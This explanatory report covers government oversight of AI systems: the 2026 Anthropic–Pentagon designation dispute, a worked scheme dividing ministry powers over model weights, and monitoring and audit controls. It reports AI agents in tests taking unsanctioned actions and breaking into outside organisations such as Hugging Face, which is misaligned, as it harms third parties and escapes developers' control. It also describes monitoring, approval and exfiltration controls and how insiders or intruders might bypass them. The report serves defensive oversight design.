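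The NSA audit has a similar limit. Motherboard asked whether the agency's lost lists had included Hal Martin, a contractor accused of stealing terabytes of NSA data. He might have misused access that the agency had granted or, if he wasn't on the lists, downloaded files for years without authorization. The answer is not in the published audit, and a count of authorized users would leave out anyone who had access without authorization.

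The reviews of the Treasury also cover a short period. The inspector general checked access only up to the end of February 2025. GAO stopped at 11 April, although the Treasury had appointed five more members to DOGE's team since February and the court began to let the team back in that day. In April 2026, GAO said it was working on a second report, which would cover later access to the payment systems and DOGE's access elsewhere in the department.

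The executive order applied across the government, but this detailed evidence comes from one Treasury bureau, which nineteen states sued and members of Congress asked GAO to examine. Daniel Berulis's claims about the National Labor Relations Board remain allegations. The Treasury findings therefore don't show whether other agencies were more or less careful. The bureau kept the request tickets, logs and laptop that revealed its mistakes, and an agency with poorer records might have given its auditors less to criticise.

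## Disputes and incidents involving AI systems in 2026

The fullest public records of who controlled an AI system in 2026 come from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and from incidents that came to light after AI tests went wrong. In the lawsuit, both sides had to explain to judges what a vendor can still do to a model after delivering it.

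### The two limits and the Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. Its terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at the time, and it cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting.

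In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on another Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

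Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger national security systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

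Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised that wider ban. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Anthropic received a letter about it the next day, but saw the supporting documents only after suing.

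### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic would have needed administrative access to the Pentagon's copy to do that, and the evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California showed that it had none.

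| Way to limit use | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|
| Terms of use | A promise in a contract, which Anthropic could not enforce technically |
| Training | Fixed on delivery; any change required a new model |
| Monitoring software | Scored requests for risk but could not block them; Anthropic could not see the scores |
| Remote control | None; Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down the model |

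Most of these details come from Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business and has an obvious interest in the outcome. But the government did not contradict him, though it had every reason to. On 17 March Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer, government lawyers were telling the court that access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's true concern.

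Their remaining argument was that Anthropic might hide something harmful in an update. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model rather than patch the old one like ordinary software, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The Pentagon therefore decided which version ran. It could still approve a bad one, since the experiments on auditors show that skilled people with full access to a model's weights can miss a planted behaviour. Lin noted that the government's record did not explain why its own tests would be insufficient. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the Pentagon would face the same problem with any company that replaced Anthropic.

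Anthropic could not see officials' requests, so it had little chance of knowing when to object. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to monitor Americans in bulk, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

During the dispute, the government's own officials cut off users. The Office of Personnel Management immediately blocked Claude, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on a platform it runs for other agencies, and leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks. NSPM-11's clause on vendors, which followed in June, would not have prevented these actions. A ministry that plans for the loss of its AI system should plan for a shutdown ordered by its own government as well as for a hostile supplier.

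### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the case went to two courts. One law, section 3252 of the military code, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin blocked that designation in March and ruled against it on 27 August. She held that an open disagreement over contract terms is not sabotage, and that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

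Part of her ruling concerns separation of duties. The Pentagon's rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a designation. Michael made the assessment instead, while he was still bargaining with Anthropic. He said reorganisations had moved the job to his office, but nobody had changed the rule. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". An official with no stake in the negotiation might have reached the same conclusion, but a court would have had less reason to suspect a pretext.

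As another check, the law requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters that did not name any milder measures.

The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, under which challenges go to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September that court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, this law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, and the majority held that the supplier need not be hostile. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the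 judges found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

The majority was worried about availability. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it accepted as reasonable the Pentagon's fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. A refusal at the wrong moment does the same damage whatever the developer intended, which is a good reason to care about a model's training as well as who can log in.

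The evidence for the fear was weaker and consisted of two events. First, Claude had refused to answer researchers at an agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. Second, Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. In the record before Lin, an unnamed executive had questioned one use of Claude, and Amodei had then confirmed that the company did not object to it. Lin considered the first event a customer-service problem and the second a question, but the appeals court read both as warnings.

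Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington because she thought this law, too, required malicious intent. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, defended the Pentagon's position after the earlier ruling. He argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a vendor of critical AI creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which neither court would have stopped it from doing. It is a weaker reason to exclude Anthropic from other companies' defence contracts, although a refusal inside a contractor's system could also disrupt an operation.

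Seventeen former national security officials asked the appeals court to reconsider its Anthropic ruling. They argued that companies will stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The majority's reading does create that risk, because every safeguard makes a model refuse something. But no court has yet applied the ruling to a safeguard that the vendor and the Pentagon agreed on in advance.

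### The position at the start of December 2026

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that Lin's permanent injunction blocks the first designation and the president's order to agencies, but the second designation, made under a different law, remains in force. The Pentagon can therefore make its contractors remove Claude from defence work, though according to Mondaq, a contractor has to act only when a contracting officer tells it to in writing.

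The Pentagon had reconsidered the designation once and confirmed it on 3 June (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. At the start of December, there was no public sign of a decision.

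Officials kept working with Anthropic throughout the dispute. Lin's ruling describes talks at the White House in April about Anthropic's Mythos model and cites news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun to use it. She saw this as evidence that the government did not believe its own warning. The Pentagon's lawyers submitted no evidence to explain why agencies treated the risk differently, though the Pentagon might argue that one agency can accept a risk in defensive cyber work that another will not accept in combat.

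### The terms other companies accepted

In January 2026 Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. At a meeting in February, he told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

Under such a clause, the law sets the only limits on use. Officials and their lawyers are the first to decide what the law allows, and few outsiders can dispute their reading when the system is on a classified network. Anthropic's terms prohibited two uses even if government lawyers considered them legal. The difference matters most for surveillance, where Amodei complained that the law had fallen behind the technology.

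OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained. Amodei was writing about a rival that had just replaced his company. Lin did not examine OpenAI's contract.

How much a safety layer protects depends on who can change it. If OpenAI's engineers operate it on the live system, OpenAI has a technical power that Anthropic never had, and Michael's warning about interference during an operation would apply more to OpenAI than to Anthropic. If the Pentagon's administrators operate it, they can also switch it off, and OpenAI may never know. A contract can require a filter without specifying who controls its settings, so a ministry that relies on a filter should have that control defined in writing.

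### The UK institute's own incident

The Pentagon feared that an outsider would misuse access, whereas a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute began with access the institute was entitled to have. The institute was testing AI systems with their safeguards off and a connection to the internet. In 10 of 122 runs, the systems took a total of 19 actions that the testers had not sanctioned.

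The institute controlled the conditions of the test runs, so it was best placed to secure them. A developer that lends an evaluator a model without safeguards cannot supervise every test. In the intrusion into the American bank regulator's email and the unauthorised use of Mythos through a contractor's credentials, outsiders obtained someone else's access. In this incident, by contrast, the people running the tests had authorised access, so stronger passwords and better vetting would not have helped.

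Evaluators have good reasons to remove a model's safeguards, and connecting it to the internet lets them see how it behaves among real websites and services. Doing both at once is dangerous because a mistake can affect people who never agreed to take part. Evaluators can avoid this by removing safeguards only on an isolated network or by limiting the model to approved sites, though they will learn less about how it behaves on the open internet. If they need to do both, they could treat it as a privileged action that requires a second person's approval and someone watching who can stop the run.

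The rate of one in twelve does not apply to a ministry's chatbot, because officials normally use a model with its safeguards on and most have no reason to give it unrestricted internet access. A cyberdefence team that has asked for the safeguards to be removed is a closer comparison.

### Developers' tests and the timing of notice

AI developers had worse incidents in their own tests. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although the agents were supposed to be isolated.

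OpenAI controlled the agents and was responsible for containing them, but Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to publicly report a problem. For at least four days, Hugging Face knew about the attack but could not ask OpenAI, the only company that could explain it. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to recognise that its own agents had carried it out. A developer may record everything its agents do and still miss an attack if nobody reads the records in time.

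On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. The first of these tests took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. As in the British case, the staff who set up the tests were authorised to run them, but the tests were not properly isolated from outside systems.

The Australian case concerns a government's own system. OpenAI learned in August of access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. The FRONTIER Act's deadline for verifiers is far shorter, at 72 hours, though it would apply to much graver risks.

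A company has reason to wait before notifying a portal's operator, because it may not know at first whether the access was real, how far it went or whose system was involved, and a mistaken warning wastes the operator's time. But only the operator can preserve the portal's logs, close the gap and warn the people whose records may be affected, and some systems delete old logs automatically. A short early notice, marked as unconfirmed, would let the operator start this work while the company finishes its investigation.

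A ministry's contract can require its vendor to notify it, but careful buying does not solve this problem because an AI system from a company that has no contract with the ministry can also reach a public website. That company's duty to tell the government would have to come from legislation or a voluntary commitment. The ministry would also need to publish a contact who can act on a warning at night, so that a developer can report quickly.

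### Cases that came to light

These cases are few, and the parties supplied most of the facts. Anthropic's account of its technical access is credible because an opponent with its own experts dropped its claim to the contrary. No such opponent challenged the developers' accounts of their test incidents. A company that investigates itself knows the most about what happened, but it also decides how far the investigation goes. METR's investigation does provide an outside view of the Hugging Face attack.

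The Pentagon's reasoning became public because Anthropic could afford to sue and the court required the government to produce its record. A smaller vendor might have accepted the Pentagon's terms or left quietly. The attack on Hugging Face came to light because the company was able to detect it. An organisation with weaker monitoring might never have noticed. A developer that looks hard for such incidents will also report more of them than one that does not, so the number of disclosures cannot show which company's tests are safest.

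None of the cases involves an official using administrative access to a government model to spy on a rival, change the model's answers or delete its logs. That is weak evidence that officials do not do these things. Such misuse would do the most harm with models on classified networks, where the people who could discover it work for the same executive or are bound to secrecy.

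## A worked division of powers for a ministry

The example ministry can divide its administrative powers so that some of the people who approve and check changes do not work for the minister. The example division below combines controls that developers, standards bodies and overseers have documented, but nobody has tested the whole arrangement. It assumes that the ministry runs a frontier model on its own machines and therefore holds the weights.

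The division adds one role, the outside approver. Parliament's administration appoints and pays three technical specialists, any one of whom can sign in that role. The minister cannot dismiss them, so no single superior could coerce both the ministry's approvers and the outside approver. British judges similarly approve surveillance warrants before the intelligence services can use them.

### Who may do what

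In the table, P marks who proposes a use of the power, A who approves it, C who carries it out and I who inspects it afterwards. Where a row has two As, both people must agree.

| Power | Minister | System owner | Administrators | Security chief | Outside approver | Internal auditor | Oversight body | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or move the weights | – | P | C | A | A | I | I | – |
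| Install new weights | – | P | C | A | A | I | I | P |
| Train a copy of the model further | – | P | C | A | – | I | I | – |
| Edit the system prompt | – | A | P, C | – | – | I | I | – |
| Switch off safeguards | – | P | C | A | A | I | I | – |
| Grant accounts and tools | – | P | C | A | – | I | I | – |
| Delete the ministry's logs | – | P | C | A | A | I | I | – |
| Change the approvers or approval rules | – | P | C | A | A | I | I | – |
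| Open emergency access | – | – | P, C | A | – | I | I | – |
| Stop the system | P | P | P, C | P | – | I | I | – |
| Restart the system | – | P | C | A | – | I | I | – |

Five powers require the outside approver's signature, because nobody can undo the theft of weights or the deletion of a log, and a bad decision about new weights, safeguards or approval rules could go unnoticed for months. The ministry approves everyday changes itself. For example, an administrator who finds a fault in the system prompt drafts a correction, the owner approves it and a different administrator installs it, perhaps within an hour.

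Ordinary users need limits too. Stix and colleagues, writing about AI companies' own staff, suggest full access for a few cleared people, such as security researchers, and limited access or none for teams such as sales. They would apply the same tiers to AI systems that use other AI systems. In the ministry, most officials would use the model with all its safeguards, while the cyberdefence team might have a version that refuses fewer requests. An AI agent would have its own account with narrow permissions.

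### Two approvals for copying weights or switching off safeguards

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company guarded the weights of its Claude Opus 4 model. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. The ministry could copy its weights in much the same way:

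1. The system owner files a request that states the purpose, the destination and a time limit.
2. The security chief checks that the destination is well enough protected.
3. The outside approver checks that the purpose justifies a copy.
4. Once both have signed, software releases the decryption key to two named administrators for two hours.
5. The administrators make the copy together, and their permission lapses.

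Software has to enforce these steps. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI developers, suggests using either approval software or a key split among several people.

The ministry can also make stolen weights hard to copy out by limiting how much data can leave the computers that hold them, as Anthropic does. This works because weights are much larger than the model's answers. In an invented example, officials receive 100,000 answers a day of about 5 kilobytes each, or half a gigabyte, and the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes. A limit of one gigabyte a day would be more than enough for the answers, but a thief who used the entire allowance would need 1,000 days to copy the model. Thiergart and colleagues propose building the limit into hardware, so that an intruder who controls the software cannot raise it. Larger transfers would have to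 travel on encrypted disks.

Anthropic called its limit preliminary in 2025. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has since blocked all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Both accounts come from the company itself. They are good evidence that a large organisation can work under such controls, but weaker evidence that the controls prevent theft.

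A request to switch off a safeguard would name the filter, the team that needs it off and when it will come back on. The ministry should also check that its filters are running, since one can be off without anyone having requested it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports such a case, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The security chief's staff could set up a program that sends the model a harmless test phrase the filter should block every hour, and alerts the internal auditor if the model answers.

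### RAND's security levels and what followed

Anthropic designed its 2025 controls to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and basic insiders. The controls' scope excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers, both of which a ministry has good reason to fear. Anthropic said its protection against sophisticated insiders still needed work.

In a 2024 report on securing model weights, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, defined five levels of protection by the attackers each could stop. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 2 professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 is meant to stop the standard operations of the most capable states, and level 5 their top-priority operations. Other researchers have adopted the scale, including Stix and colleagues, who recommended at least level 4 by the time an AI system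 can replace a top AI researcher. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, RAND also found that companies might be unable to keep out a determined state without government help.

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues turns level 5 into specific requirements. It assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Developers would keep the weights on a network with no outside connection, and at least two authorized people would have to be present in the rooms that house it. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether companies can vet their staff well enough to resist a state. A ministry has an advantage here because it can use government security clearances. But it could not simply buy this level of protection in 2026, because today's AI chips lack some of the security features that the draft requires. Thiergart and colleagues hope to make level 5 achievable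 by 2028 or 2029.

NIST is working on more general guidance, a planned series of overlays that adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system, including chatbots and AI agents. It had intended to publish a first draft for comment early in the financial year that began in October 2025, but on 20 October 2026 NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still contained only a concept paper and an annotated outline, which covers AI that makes predictions, not chatbots. Organisations will be free to adopt as much or as little of the guidance as they like. For now, the ministry itself has to choose controls from the general catalogue, including dual authorization, which FedRAMP does not require.

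### Audit logs copied to the oversight body

Whenever an administrator acts, the AI system immediately sends a record to a server that the oversight body owns. The server accepts new records from the ministry but no commands, so the ministry's administrators cannot alter or delete records already sent. Each record has a serial number. A missing number, or five minutes without any signal, triggers an alert at the oversight body.

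An administrator who controls the AI system could still falsify a record before the system sends it. The approval software and the network equipment should therefore send their own records, so that a false entry in one log conflicts with the others.

The ministry should keep officials' conversations with the model and send the oversight body only a digital fingerprint of each, because a second full copy would give spies another place to steal them. If an inspector later asks for a conversation, the fingerprint will reveal any change to the text. It cannot restore a conversation that the ministry has destroyed, but it proves that one existed.

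Somebody also has to read the records promptly. Anthropic's first test incident occurred in April 2026, but the company did not begin reviewing its transcripts until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. The oversight body could require its staff to examine any change to weights, safeguards or approval rules within one working day.

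### A read-only inspection account

The oversight body's account lets its inspectors read the system prompt, the filter and tool settings, the approval records, the current list of administrators and the fingerprint of the running weights, but not change anything or download the weights. Their read access is unimpeded, and only the oversight body receives the record of what they read.

Stix and colleagues propose something similar for AI companies. An oversight board would have dashboards showing who uses an internal model and how, review that use daily, and audit people's permissions regularly, especially after a near miss. Their board would also decide whether to deploy the model, a power the ministry's oversight body would not have because it would then be inspecting its own decisions.

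The ministry should test the account before the system goes into use, to avoid the delay that Norway's overseers faced.

### A sealed copy of the model for tests

When administrators install new weights, they make a second copy in the same session, under the same approvals. An inspector watches, records the fingerprint and seals the machine that holds the copy. The ministry keeps each copy for two years after it stops using that version, so that it cannot avoid an audit by replacing the model.

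To test the model, the oversight body brings in an evaluator, who can question it, read its internal signals or train it further on the isolated machine. The rules that Anthropic set for outside evaluators after the 2026 incidents are a useful starting point:

- The test machine has no internet connection by default, and the evaluator confirms this before every test.
- The model first looks for ways out of the test environment while people closely supervise it.
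- The evaluator checks that the task is possible, because a model that cannot complete a task may look for a way round it outside the test.
- The instructions state which targets and actions are allowed, and a monitor ends the test if the model goes beyond them.

The sealed copy is useful only if it matches the model that officials use. *AI Integrity* recommends checking the fingerprint of the running weights periodically, ideally through a hardware-protected channel. If the administrators' own software reports the fingerprint, a dishonest administrator could send the approved fingerprint while running a different model.

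Skilled testers may miss a fault even in a faithful copy. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic said its audits before release had not revealed such severe misalignment, meaning a tendency of its models to act against their developers' intentions. If the ministry keeps old copies, evaluators can at least retest them when methods improve.

### Emergency access that expires

Suppose a faulty setting late one evening lets officials see case files they have no right to read. The duty administrator needs wider powers to find the fault. She states the reason, and the security chief or a deputy approves it. Software grants her the powers, immediately notifies the oversight body, and withdraws them after two hours. The internal auditor reviews everything she did within three working days.

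Emergency access does not include copying weights, deleting logs or changing the approval rules. None of these would repair the fault, and each could help somebody hide misuse. An approved backup at another site makes an emergency copy of the weights unnecessary, even if there is a fire at the data centre.

Staff may start to use emergency access because it is quicker than the normal procedure. When Anthropic published its controls in 2025, it was still working to reduce the number of exceptions and bypasses. The ministry could require the outside approver's signature from the third emergency use in a month onward, and have the internal auditor report the total number of uses to parliament each year.

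### A separate check on the oversight body's security

The oversight body now holds logs and an account that spies would want. Anthropic asks outside evaluators to commit to its security rules before they test models with reduced safeguards, and it can refuse to work with those who do not. The ministry's security chief should not have the same power to refuse an overseer, because the chief could easily use it to end an awkward inspection.

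Parliament's administration would instead hire an independent team to try to break into the oversight body's server and accounts once a year and after any incident. The team would report to the oversight body and parliament's administration, and tell the security chief about any fault that endangered the ministry. If the security chief suspected that someone had stolen an inspector's credentials, parliament's administration could suspend the inspector's account for up to 72 hours, but would have to provide a replacement account within a day.

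### Five tests

Suppose the minister orders an unlawful change to the system prompt, telling the model to rate complaints from opposition-run cities as less urgent. The minister can pressure the owner and the administrators, so the change may well go through. The oversight body receives the record within seconds and can read the new instruction, but officials will work with distorted ratings until somebody intervenes. The division of powers can block an order in advance only if the order needs the outside approver's signature, such as an order to install a model trained to favour the governing party.

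Staff who object to such an order need a safe way to say so. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel that must resolve complaints as well as record them. A representative would speak for the objector, who could remain anonymous. But in a ministry with six administrators, the minister might easily guess who had complained.

A thief who steals one administrator's password and security key can draft a harmful edit but cannot approve it, and cannot copy the weights without help. The thief can also stop the system repeatedly until the security chief closes the account. A more skilled intruder might take control of the machine that runs the approval software and bypass the approvals. Thiergart and colleagues would make this harder by letting only tested and digitally signed programs run on machines with access to the weights. If the intruder got through anyway, the limit on outgoing data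 would slow the theft of the model but would not stop the intruder from changing its answers.

The security chief might block an inspection by claiming an inspector's account was unsafe. The inspector would have a new account within a day, and the logs would keep arriving in the meantime. The chief could instead disconnect the line to the oversight body and call it maintenance. The loss of contact would trigger an alert within five minutes, but someone would still have to reconnect the line, so the oversight body would need a legal right to enter the building and use the system there, as Norway's committee can.

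If the vendor withdraws, the ministry can keep running its own copy if the contract allows it. The copy will no longer receive repairs, so the ministry should move to another model in the meantime. *AI Integrity* suggests buying from several developers so that officials can use one company's model to check another's work. The second model could also serve as a replacement, but only if staff have already tested it on the ministry's tasks. A vendor that hosts the model itself can end the service at once, and nothing in the table would prevent that.

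The duty administrator can stop a misbehaving system without anyone's approval, because this sometimes has to happen at night. The model may already have started jobs on other systems, so the same command should also cancel its credentials there. The software should then alert the owner, the security chief and the oversight body at the same time. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an American precedent from 1959, a system that sent urgent intelligence to all its recipients at once. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Restarting the AI system requires the system owner, the security chief and an administrator, so a mistaken stop at night could leave officials without it until morning.

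### Where the division fails

The outside approver is independent of the minister but may not be of the governing party. If one party controls both the ministry and parliament, it could appoint compliant specialists and pressure the oversight body. Parliament could require opposition support for these appointments, but a large enough majority could repeal that rule.

The ministry also depends on whoever maintains the approval software. Changing the approval rules takes two signatures, but a technician could hide a bypass in a routine update. A second technician should review each update, although the two could conspire or the reviewer could miss the bypass. Dividing powers offers even less protection against behaviour the vendor has hidden in the model, since every approver would be approving weights that nobody fully understands.

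Approvers may also stop reading what they sign. *AI Integrity* recommends testing training-data filters by planting samples they should catch. The internal auditor could test approvers similarly, by occasionally filing an improper request and seeing whether anyone refuses it. The auditor would need to be able to cancel the request if both approvers signed.

### Costs in staff, delay and insiders

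The full version might need 18 people, many of them part-time:

| Role | People |
|---|---|
| System owner and deputy | 2 |
| Administrators | 6 |
| Security chief and deputy | 2 |
| Outside approvers | 3 |
| Internal auditor | 1 |
| Oversight body's inspectors and technicians | 4 |

These numbers are planning assumptions. With six administrators, each would be on call at night one week in six. The approvers, auditor and oversight staff are eight more insiders whom a spy could recruit. None of the eight can change the live system, but a corrupt outside approver would remove one of the two barriers to copying the weights.

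Approving a copy of the weights might take a day or two. Testing a new model could take several weeks, and officials would meanwhile keep using the old one, with any security holes that the new one fixes. The ministry could shorten the tests for urgent fixes, at the risk of missing a fault.

Anthropic's experience gives some idea of how much effort security takes at a developer. The company reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related jobs in May 2025. It also reported that in 2026 it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that its product teams paused most new features. A ministry that only runs a model has less to protect than a company that builds models. But *AI Integrity* warns that such measures slow people down enough to discourage organisations from adopting them. It also notes that dividing knowledge among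 teams gives more power to the few people who understand the whole system.

### A version for a small agency

An agency with 60 employees and two technicians cannot fill these roles. At Anthropic's 2025 proportion, it would have about three people working on security. It could use a model that the vendor hosts, which leaves the weights with the vendor, and keep a smaller set of controls:

- One technician drafts changes to the system prompt, the agency's head approves them and the other technician installs them.
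- The vendor sends the audit logs directly to the oversight body, so the agency's technicians cannot intercept them.
- The oversight body has a read-only account and a separate test account on the same version of the model, in place of a sealed copy.
- A security office that serves several agencies approves administrative access for an hour at a time, and must agree before anyone switches off a safeguard.
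- Either technician or the vendor's night staff can stop the system.

This version costs much less but relies more on the vendor, whose engineers could replace the model without the agency's technicians noticing. The contract should require the vendor to give notice of every new version of the model and let the oversight body's evaluators test it. The shared security office is also an attractive target, since one stolen account there could help a thief get into several agencies. An agency that can afford only one of these controls should start with the logs, because without them nobody outside can tell whether its staff follow the other rules.
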